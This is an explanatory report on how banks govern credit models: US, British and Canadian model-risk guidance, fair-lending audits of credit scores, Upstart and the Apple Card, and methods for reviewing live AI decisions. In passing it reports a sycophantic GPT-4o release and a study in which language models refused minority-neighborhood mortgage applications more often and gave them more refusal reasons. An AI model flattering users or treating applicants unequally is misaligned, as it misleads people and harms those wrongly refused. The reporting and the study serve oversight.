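The agencies' advice covers the models within one bank, so it doesn't solve the problem of several banks relying on one supplier. A bank can't see its competitors' model inventories, so regulators that examine many banks are better placed to notice a shared supplier.

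### Models from outside suppliers

A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, training data or method, because the supplier regards them as trade secrets. The agencies still expect the bank to validate the model, using its own staff or an outside firm. The bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, then rely more on monitoring and on comparing predictions with outcomes. If the bank has customised the model, it should also justify and test its changes.

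A lender that buys credit scores could check whether borrowers with higher scores repay more often. It could also score the same customers every month and investigate sudden jumps. This monthly check might have alerted lenders to Equifax's coding error in 2022, but they couldn't have fixed the error themselves. They would have had to stop using the scores or wait for Equifax to fix it.

Banks also follow separate guidance on suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067* (2025), submitted to the White House science office, describes it as covering the whole relationship, from planning and background checks through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination. The contract stage matters for models because a bank has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can ask for test results and advance notice of updates that are hard to obtain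 later. In September 2026, regulators proposed new guidance on suppliers in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and other AI models, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies left out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender replaced its scorecard with a language model that reads applications, the decisions would be the same but the guidance would no longer apply.

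The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They still planned to do so in May, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), and in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The request doesn't appear among the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) up to 4 December, so its specific questions are still unknown.

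In the meantime, three top US regulators have been privately asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, whether they use agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) also gave its examiners a framework for this kind of AI. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, and its sixteen components include testing, monitoring, human control and suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

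The framework uses different risk criteria from SR 26-2. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the power people have given it and the amount of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By that standard, a crude income-averaging rule that sends out debt notices would deserve close attention.

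The OCC also distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each output before the bank uses it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Approving each output would bring back much of the work the lender wanted to save, since somebody would have to look at a million applications. Watching takes less work, but the person has to notice a problem in time. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It also says banks may adapt their validation to systems whose suppliers update them continuously or whose answers vary.

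The framework is weaker on shared faults than the guidance for conventional models. The OCC writes that the framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk across a bank. Yet if a bank uses one language model for lending, fraud detection and customer service, a fault in that model could affect all three.

### British and Canadian rules

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The authority also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that strongly affect business decisions, even if these don't count as models. This request comes closer than the US definition to covering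 a rule that refuses seasonal workers.

Canada's banking regulator completed its guideline on models in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, and includes retirement as a stage of a model's life cycle. A Canadian lender that replaced a scorecard with a language model would therefore stay under the same guideline, while SR 26-2 would no longer cover the model of a US lender that did so.

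### Staff, delay and the banks' complaints

The average very large bank in RMA's survey has 115 validators. If a full validation takes one person six months, they can complete 230 a year. Suppose such a bank has 1,000 models, 100 of them highly important. It could validate those 100 every two years and the rest every five, which comes to 230 a year. Validating all 1,000 every year would take 500 people. The numbers are invented apart from the 115, but they show why banks care so much about whether they can put off validating their less important models.

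Bankers complained that the old guidance was slow to apply and hard to interpret. The Consumer Bankers Association argued in October 2025 that clarifying the guidance, then nearly 15 years old, would remove barriers to using AI. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, describes validators who applied fixed annual reviews to models that updated in real time, and banks that couldn't find out whether a language model counted as a "model". It quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, saying the guidance created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty".

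These are interested parties, but delay can harm applicants as well as banks. The hypothetical model makes 10,000 fewer errors a year than the underwriters, so if validation delays it by three months, about 2,500 more people get a wrong decision than if the lender had started using it at once. The allowance for urgent use helps, provided that banks don't treat every launch as urgent.

The new guidance removes some uncertainty but leaves bankers to work out many questions about AI for themselves, especially about agents (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). Banks now have more freedom to decide how often to check a scorecard, but less guidance on what would be a sufficient check of a lending agent.

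### Does it prevent losses?

The savings from model risk management are difficult to measure. When validators reject a bad model, nobody sees the losses it would have caused. Examiners' findings about individual banks are mostly confidential. Banks also don't choose at random which models to validate, so there is no natural experiment like the one at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

The clearest public case is a failure of model review at JPMorgan. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, the bank's reviewers approved a new model for estimating how much its investment office might lose on a bad day. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own report (2013) found that staff had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of the intended average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The reviewers had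 relied heavily on test results from the office that wanted the model. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, and the office's trades eventually lost more than $6 billion.

The trades caused the losses, and the model only helped to hide the danger. Still, the bank's reviewers and approval process failed to stop a mistake that someone could have found by recalculating a few cells. This is evidence against assuming that a bank with a validation department has effective challenge. One famous failure can't show how often the process works, though, and ordinary successes don't make the news.

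A rough calculation suggests that the checks don't have to work very often to be worth paying for. Suppose the lender pays $100,000 for a validation every two years, or $50,000 a year, and another $100,000 a year for an analyst who spends half the year monitoring the model. The earlier example assumed a 2% yearly chance of a common fault that would add 360,000 errors. If the checks prevented half of these faults, they would prevent an average of 3,600 errors a year, at a cost of about $42 per error. A single bad loan can easily cost more than that. If the checks prevented only one fault in fifty, the cost would be just over $1,000 per error, and the case for them would be less clear.

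### What banks replaced and what they added

For loans that models decide, banks have largely replaced the review of each officer with a continuing review of each model, which involves an inventory, validators, analysts, internal auditors and outside examiners. They still review the underwriters who handle other loans. Validating and monitoring the model costs the lender $150,000 a year, or $0.15 per decision, compared with $2.00 for quality review of the underwriters. If the lender also keeps rereading 1% of the model's decisions, the total is $0.55. The lender therefore gains economies of scale, even though it must pay for the checking every year that the model is in use. A second model for another kind of loan would need its own validation and monitoring, plus a check for any faults it might share with the first.

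## What have audits of credit-scoring models found?

A bank's validators mainly check whether a credit model predicts repayment. Fair-lending auditors also check whether the model disadvantages applicants of a particular race, sex or age, and whether the lender could avoid this. The few public audits of US credit models reached different conclusions, partly because the auditors measured fairness differently.

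### From a loan officer's judgment to a score

Loan officers used to judge applicants mainly from experience. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes this as slow and costly, and as inconsistent because officers weighed the same facts differently. Their judgment could also be prejudiced. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), credit managers before the mid-1970s often assumed that women couldn't manage money or would earn less after having children, and a woman typically needed a man to co-sign.

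A credit score replaces that judgment with a formula. Developers take many people's credit records from one date and find out who fell seriously behind on a debt over the next year or two. They then give weight to the facts in the earlier records that best predicted who would fall behind. For example, a scorecard might start everyone at 500 points, add 10 for each year of credit history and subtract 60 for a recent missed payment. Someone with 12 years of history and one recent missed payment would score 560, and a lender with a cut-off of 550 would approve the loan.

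### How auditors test a score

US lenders generally can't ask about race, except on mortgage applications. Auditors therefore often have to estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses, before they can compare groups.

Auditors can check a score's accuracy, meaning whether people with higher scores default less often within each group. They can also check its calibration, meaning whether people with the same score default equally often whatever their group. If 5% of all borrowers with a score of 560 default, but only 3% of recent immigrants with that score do, the score understates how likely those immigrants are to repay.

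For approvals, auditors usually divide one group's approval rate by another's, as in the four-fifths test, and call the result the adverse impact ratio. If a lender approves 51% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. That passes the four-fifths test but would fail the stricter threshold of 0.90 in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. For prices, auditors can divide the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all applicants' rates. If the averages are 18% and 16.5% and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, the result is 0.25, just under the 0.30 that Relman Colfax treats as serious.

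An accurate, well-calibrated score can still produce a large approval gap if one group has more debts and missed payments. US law has traditionally dealt with such gaps through the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. Applying it means determining whether the model disadvantages the group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether there is a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning another model that could serve that need with less harm.

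Auditors also look for proxies, which are inputs that predict default only or mostly because they correlate with a protected trait. One test is to rebuild the model using data from a single group. If everyone in the sample has the same race, an input that mattered only as a stand-in for race should lose its weight.

Changing only an applicant's race can miss discrimination through proxies. It may also produce a person who hardly exists in the real population, because the postcode and job stay the same, as *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out. The paper instead compares real applicants from different groups whose finances are similar. A more ambitious test estimates what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group all along, including everything else that might have changed as a result. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles that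 found no study applying this idea to real credit data.

### A small search for a fairer model

Suppose a lender's model uses income, debts, missed payments, length of credit history and time at the current address. The auditor removes or limits some of these inputs, retrains the model each time and records its prediction error.

| Version of the model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Average error |
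|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 100 |
| Without time at address | 59% | 52% | 0.88 | 103 |
| Also counts at most ten years of credit history | 58% | 54% | 0.93 | 107 |
| Without address or credit history length | 57% | 55% | 0.96 | 125 |

The last version is much less accurate, so the lender has a good reason to reject it. The lender has a weaker reason to reject the version without time at address. Suppose the averages come from five batches of past loans. The current model's errors on them were 88, 94, 100, 106 and 112, while this version's were 90, 98, 102, 110 and 115. This version did worse on every batch, but by only three points on average, which is much less than the current model's results vary between batches.

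Real searches try far more combinations and also adjust the training settings. An auditor should check that an alternative doesn't help one group by harming another. Even then, somebody has to decide whether a small but consistent loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### The Federal Reserve's 2007 study

Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study whether credit scores harmed minorities and other protected groups. Staff obtained the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, with an update from December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied information on race, sex, age and birthplace, which credit records mostly lack. Staff examined two commercial scores and built their own model, which used 19 of the 312 available facts about each person's credit history.

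In every group, people with higher scores defaulted less often, but average scores differed widely. On a scale that ranked everyone from 1 to 100, the average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Accounting for age, sex, marital status and neighborhood reduced the gap between white and Black people by more than half and the gap between white and Hispanic people by about three-quarters.

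The scores were not perfectly calibrated. Black borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers with the same scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants defaulted less often. The Federal Reserve Board couldn't fully explain these differences because it had no data on individuals' wealth, income or employment.

When staff rebuilt their model using data on people of a single race, scores hardly changed, so they concluded that none of its inputs was a substantial proxy for race. Length of credit history, however, partly stood in for age. An age-neutral model, rebuilt without that effect, gave older people higher scores and younger people and recent immigrants lower ones. Removing length of credit history would have reduced accuracy too much, because it also predicted default among people of the same age. Staff found that accuracy fell less if they kept it but gave it the weight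 it had in the age-neutral model.

This is good evidence about credit-history scores in 2003 and 2004, but it doesn't cover the more complex models that many lenders have adopted since. Calvin Bradford criticised flaws in the study in a commentary on an article version, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*. The study also couldn't show whether scores were fairer than loan officers. Credit had become more available since the early 1980s, but scoring was already so common that there was little direct evidence of its effects.

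### Upstart and the disputed alternative

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax examine its model. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by students' entrance test scores and used graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly serve minorities.

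The law firm Relman Colfax found approval ratios below 0.90 for Black applicants in several periods. The public version of its report omits the exact figures to protect confidential information. The firm and its statisticians found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but their method couldn't test whether inputs combined inside the model to form a proxy.

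They then searched for alternative models. Model 2 reduced the disparity for Black applicants, with an average error 4.8 points higher than the existing model's. Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher.

Relman Colfax compared these differences with how much the existing model's average error might vary by chance. It estimated a standard error of 10 points and treated any alternative within that range as good enough, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. In the invented example, the standard error is about 4.2 points, so the version without time at address would pass.

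Upstart instead compares two models on the same batches of loans and checks whether one is consistently better. In the invented example, the average difference of three points has a standard error of only about 0.45, so the alternative would fail Upstart's test. The two methods disagree because some batches are harder for both models. Upstart's comparison removes that shared variation, while Relman Colfax uses it to set how much worse an alternative may perform.

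Neither method directly measures whether the loss of accuracy matters. Relman Colfax's allowance depends on how much testing the auditor does. With the 15 batches that Upstart normally uses, it would shrink from 10 points to about 5, even though the loss of accuracy from using Model 2 would be the same. With enough data, Upstart's method can reject an alternative over a difference too small for any investor to notice.

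Relman Colfax also estimated that Model 2 would have increased the number of applicants accepting loans by 3.7%, raising Upstart's fees, but reduced the expected profits of its lenders and investors by 3.6%. For Model 4, the increase was 10.5% and the reduction 12.2%. These estimates assumed that the existing model's predictions were correct, which Relman Colfax knew was untrue. In a separate test, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to build it but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This supports the view that small differences may fade in use, but the evidence is weaker because the auditors had used data from the later period to choose the model's inputs.

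Upstart had replaced its model before Relman Colfax finished, so the auditors recommended a method for future models rather than recommending Model 2. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and regular searches for alternatives. It rejected the recommendation to allow some loss of accuracy, arguing that investors depended on the best possible predictions. Relman Colfax replied that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must be exactly as accurate as a model optimised for accuracy, and that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

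The parties never resolved whether a slightly less accurate model would have been good enough. Upstart said its own new search technique could reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax didn't verify the claim. After an earlier finding of approval gaps, Upstart called them "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question about accuracy.

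### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple said he had also received a much higher limit than his wife. The card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, reviewed both cases and raised the women's limits to match their husbands' within days.

The New York State Department of Financial Services then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It used regression to estimate the relationship between sex and the bank's decisions, holding other differences between applicants constant. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision for each person who had complained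 to the Department. Couples who shared their money often had different credit records, for example because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

This result is persuasive on the original accusation, but it is narrower in scope than the Upstart audit. If a wife has a thinner credit record because only her husband's name is on the mortgage, a regression that adjusts for credit records treats the difference as legitimate. Relman Colfax made no such adjustment when measuring disparities, because even a legitimate input may have a less harmful substitute. The Apple Card model could therefore treat men and women with equivalent records alike and still give women lower limits on average.

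The inquiry did find problems in how the bank dealt with customers. A customer service agent couldn't explain the entrepreneur's result, and cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms. The law required the bank to give reasons for refusals but not for low limits. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period after the complaints, and later introduced a programme to tell some rejected applicants how to qualify. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Testing only the scoring model would not have revealed the poor explanations or the wait to appeal.

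### Language models as underwriters

In the newest audit, *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open language models on mortgage applications. They took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each, they made a second version that kept the applicant's income, debts and loan but replaced the neighborhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighborhoods had similar relative incomes.

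Three of the models refused the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the otherwise identical ones. A fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighborhood. An audit of approval rates would have missed this difference, which matters because refused applicants need to know what to fix before applying again.

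Agarwal and colleagues also tried three instructions meant to prevent bias, including one to ignore the neighborhood. None worked consistently, and some made the disparities larger. But in an earlier study, from 2024, Bowen and colleagues stated applicants' race directly to GPT-4 Turbo and found that an instruction to be unbiased largely removed the gap in approvals.

Agarwal and colleagues' results don't show how often lenders' systems discriminate. Real lenders had refused all the applications in the sample, and the models received no credit scores. The researchers also told the models the neighborhood's minority share, which a lender could leave out. The experiment is more useful as a warning against giving a language model sensitive information and relying on instructions not to use it. It also shows how little computing power an auditor needs to test a model, since all 267,936 responses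 came from models running on a single graphics processor.

Some systems split the work between several AI agents. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) used simulated credit applications to audit both the final decision and the steps before it, such as scoring and extra scrutiny. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested whether approvals rose with credit scores, a basic check of whether the model takes creditworthiness into account. It then compared applicants with Black and white names within each band of scores.

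### Loan officers compared with models

None of these audits tested loan officers and models on the same applicants. Mortgage studies come closer because US lenders must record applicants' race.

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022) compared online and traditional lenders using mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies charge for default risk according to a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to house prices. Lenders bear little default risk on these loans, so differences in risk shouldn't explain why two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pay different rates.

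A 2019 version of the study found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. In that version, the disparity was 40% smaller at online lenders than at lenders who dealt with borrowers face to face. In the published version, online lenders' disparities were similar to other lenders' for guaranteed mortgages and smaller only for some federally insured ones. Lending online therefore didn't reliably eliminate the difference in price. A pricing algorithm can also charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. Interest rates may not reflect the full cost of a loan, because borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo found in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021) that such payments offset the differences in rates on federally insured loans.

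*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) provides better evidence on approvals. Its data included the lender's final decision and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system that didn't receive the applicant's race. The systems recommended fewer minority applicants for approval, mainly because those applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their income or home value. With such differences accounted for, lenders still refused minority applicants about one to two percentage points more often. Risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of this gap. Replacing loan officers could remove only whatever bias they add, which in these data seems small compared with the disparities that come from applicants' finances and credit records.

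Automation helped more in the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave businesses emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Howell and colleagues found that banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their loan processing. Lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so the result is about access and processing, and doesn't show that models judge risk more fairly.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research by Fuster and colleagues in which machine-learning credit models predicted default better on average than traditional methods but produced larger racial disparities.

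These studies can't fully separate the effects of human decisions from those of models, because borrowers choose between online lenders and branches, and the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. The data also leave out people who didn't apply because they expected to be refused, and don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### When some applicants have less data

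A score can be fair by several of these tests and still be less useful for people with little credit history. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 are safe borrowers with a 5% chance of default and 200 are risky borrowers with a 30% chance. The average risk in each group is 10%. The lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

The first group has detailed credit records, so the model identifies the 800 safe borrowers and the lender approves them. The second group's records are too thin to distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones, so the model assigns everyone a 10% risk and the lender refuses all 1,000. The lender therefore turns away 800 safe borrowers in the second group, even though the model's predictions are well calibrated in both. If the cut-off were 12%, the lender would instead approve everyone in the second group, including the 200 risky borrowers.

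Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores were less precise for disadvantaged groups, mainly because of the information in their credit records rather than the design of the models. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. Searching for an alternative model that uses the same records would do little to close the gap in precision.

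The Federal Reserve Board found that credit scores understated how well recent immigrants repaid, because their short US credit histories made them look like young borrowers, who default more often. It suggested collecting information on rent and other regular bills, and on credit histories from other countries. A loan officer could already ask an applicant for this information, but how much it helped would depend on the officer. A lender could collect it more consistently by using its model to refer applicants with thin credit records to someone who asks for more information.

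### What the law requires

US lenders now have less legal reason to look for fairer models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still bans intentional discrimination, but the CFPB now interprets it as not allowing claims based on disparate impact. The agency set out this interpretation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

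The rule may not last. Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

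Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. The CFPB's rule can't overturn that decision. States can enforce their own laws too. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts that it hadn't adequately tested its AI underwriting models for disparate impact. One disputed input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which resembles the education data that started the dispute over Upstart.

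On 17 April 2026, when the banking agencies updated their guidance on model risk management, the OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The 1997 guidance had warned banks that a scoring system could be unlawful if they could replace an input with a comparably predictive one that produced a less discriminatory result. This warning was an early official description of a less discriminatory alternative. The withdrawal doesn't change the underlying laws, but examiners and banks now have less advice on how to apply them to models.

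The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of credit-scoring systems to check their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These requirements, postponed from August 2026, take effect in December 2027. The Act generally lets these suppliers assess their own compliance, so it doesn't guarantee an independent audit.

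## Which checks are still needed after an audit?

After an audit, the invented lender knows roughly how often its model was wrong on about 2,000 past applications. It doesn't know whether the model is failing this month, and nearly all of the wrong decisions still stand.

### Releasing a new version in stages

The lender can start by giving a new version only 1% of applications, or about 190 a week, while the old version decides the rest. If the new version gets 40% of its decisions wrong, it harms about 77 people in the first week instead of about 7,700. Reviewers can read all 190 files for less than $8,000.

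A week of staged release would reveal a large fault that shows up in the files. But the week's 190 applications would include only about four seasonal workers, and no borrower would have had time to default. Staged release can also only reveal problems that somebody measures. For example, OpenAI first tried its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. A lender that stages new models but not other changes could still release an error like Equifax's, which came from new code on a server.

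The main drawback is delay. If the new version would make 10,000 fewer errors a year, each extra week of using it on only 1% of cases means about 190 more wrong decisions.

### Random review of live decisions

Once the model is in full use, reviewers can reread a random 1% of its decisions. This amounts to about 40 files each working day and costs $400,000 a year. On a normal day they would find one or two errors. If the model started getting 40% of decisions wrong, they would find about 16 a day and almost certainly notice the change.

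Smaller faults take longer to find. If the error rate rose from 4% to 5%, a month's files would contain about 42 errors instead of 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lender might need several months to be sure.

The cost depends on how precise an estimate the lender wants and how long each file takes, but hurried review can be nearly worthless. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles. When the person sued doesn't respond, the creditor can ask to win by default, and court staff have to check the request, which takes them about four minutes. The court rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although the researchers found six that it should have rejected outright. The researchers' own assistants took 14 minutes a case. At $50 an hour, four minutes of review cost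 about $3 and 14 minutes about $12, while the lender's $40 pays for 48 minutes.

Random review is also an expensive way to correct individual decisions. At an error rate of 4%, reviewers read 25 files for every error they find, so each correction costs $1,000.

### Reviewing the doubtful cases

Reviewers would find more errors if they concentrated on decisions that are likely to be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* describes a way to do this while limiting the share of the model's errors that nobody reviews. Each decision comes with a confidence score, either from the model or from a separate checking system. An expert reads every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a random few of the others. Whenever the expert finds an error, the threshold moves:

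new threshold = old threshold + step × (1 − *π* − *α*) ÷ *π*

Here *α* is the share of errors that may escape review, and *π* is the chance that the expert would read the case. That chance is 1 below the threshold and equals the spot-check rate above it.

Suppose the lender allows 10% of errors to escape, spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions and uses a step size of 0.001. An error in a decision below the confidence threshold lowers the threshold by 0.0001. An error found in a spot-check raises the threshold by 0.017, because that error represents about 20 such errors, 19 of them in decisions nobody read. The threshold settles where these changes balance, which is where about 10% of errors escape.

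The paper proves that the expected share of errors escaping review differs from *α* by at most (1 ÷ step + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ the expected number of errors. For the lender, this limit is about 2.6 percentage points over a year. The result holds without assumptions about the applicants or the quality of the confidence scores.

Bad scores make the method expensive, though. If the scores did not help identify errors, the lender would have to read about 90% of its files, at a cost of $36 million. If the least confident 20% of decisions contained about nine-tenths of the errors, reviewers would read about 240,000 files for $9.6 million and correct about 36,000 errors. Each correction would cost $267, far less than with random review. But the total is nearly five times what the lender spent on reviewing its underwriters' work, so it would be spending more to reduce errors.

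The lender also has to choose the right limit. One version in the paper limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. A lender whose model is wrong 4% of the time could promise to keep that share below 5% without reviewing any files.

The proof assumes that the expert is always right. If reviewers missed 30% of the errors in the cases they checked, about 37% of all errors would remain instead of 10%. Since the limit applies to errors overall, the remaining ones could all affect the same group of applicants.

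### When the model is confidently wrong

A model that treats the off-season as unemployment may assign high confidence to every refusal of a seasonal worker. Reviewers who read only low-confidence cases would see none of those 20,000 refusals, and might conclude that the model mainly makes mistakes on borderline applicants. A 5% spot-check would show them about 1,000 of the refusals.

Confidence scores are often misleading. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to answer exam questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. On a test that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by about 10 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and about 60 for the worst.

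Confidence scores can still make a random sample slightly more efficient. Choi and colleagues grouped one model's answers by confidence, then sampled at random within each group. With 200 checked answers, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave an estimate of the model's accuracy that was typically off by 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points because too many of the checks went to small groups.

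### Comparing the model with others

Another way to find doubtful cases is to run a second model on every application and have people read the ones where the two models disagree. Suppose each model is wrong about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about 77,000 applications a year. Reviewers could read these for $3.1 million and correct all but 1,600 of the first model's errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the models would disagree about 38,000 applications, and reviewers would miss 20,800 errors because both models made them. Either way, each correction would cost about $80, which makes this the cheapest method so far for errors that the models don't share.

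Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a system that combines several similarly accurate models and sends a case to an expert if the models agree only weakly or if small changes to the case affect their predictions. Far fewer errors went unreviewed than when a single model was checked this way, though referrals increased moderately. They also warn that models can agree and all be wrong.

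Adding more AI reviewers built on one model doesn't solve this, since at a correlation of 0.5 they never amount to more than two independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest another way to see the problem. Suppose 10% of faults can't be detected by any reviewer built on a particular model, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. One reviewer misses 28% of faults, two miss 13.6%, and a thousand miss 10%. One reviewer on that model and one on an unrelated model, each missing 28% independently, would together miss 7.8%. The advantage of using unrelated models depends on the share of faults that all reviewers on the same model miss. If that share were only 1%, ten reviewers on the same model would do better than two on unrelated models.

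Models from different companies also share errors when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on judging which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a group of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading models still had the most accurate majority vote, so a lender shouldn't choose reviewers for their independence alone.

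Unanimous agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be differences of opinion.

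### When an automated judge saves money

If the lender only wants to know its model's error rate, an AI judge can do some of the reviewers' work. People first have to measure how often the judge accepts right decisions (*s*) and wrong ones (*f*). The share of the model's decisions that are right is then:

(share of decisions the judge accepts − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For example, if the judge accepts 95% of right decisions, 30% of wrong ones and 92.4% of all decisions, the model is right 96% of the time.

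Using this judge would increase the human work. Each figure in the formula comes from a sample, and the division magnifies any mistake in it. By Choi and colleagues' method, the lender would need people to check more than three times as many files to calibrate the judge as to measure the model's error rate directly.

A judge that accepted 99% of right decisions and only 10% of wrong ones would do better. The lender could spend about $47,000 on about 940 human reviews and 15,000 judgments at $0.60 each, and get the same precision as from 2,000 human reviews, which cost $80,000. This judge would save money as long as a human review cost more than about $6.

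That calculation leaves out the work of finding wrong decisions to calibrate the judge on. Calibration needs about 105 of them, and at an error rate of 4%, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 files to find them, more than the 2,000 they were trying to avoid reading. The judge therefore makes sense mainly for a lender that already has a representative collection of known errors or can use one calibration for several versions of its model.

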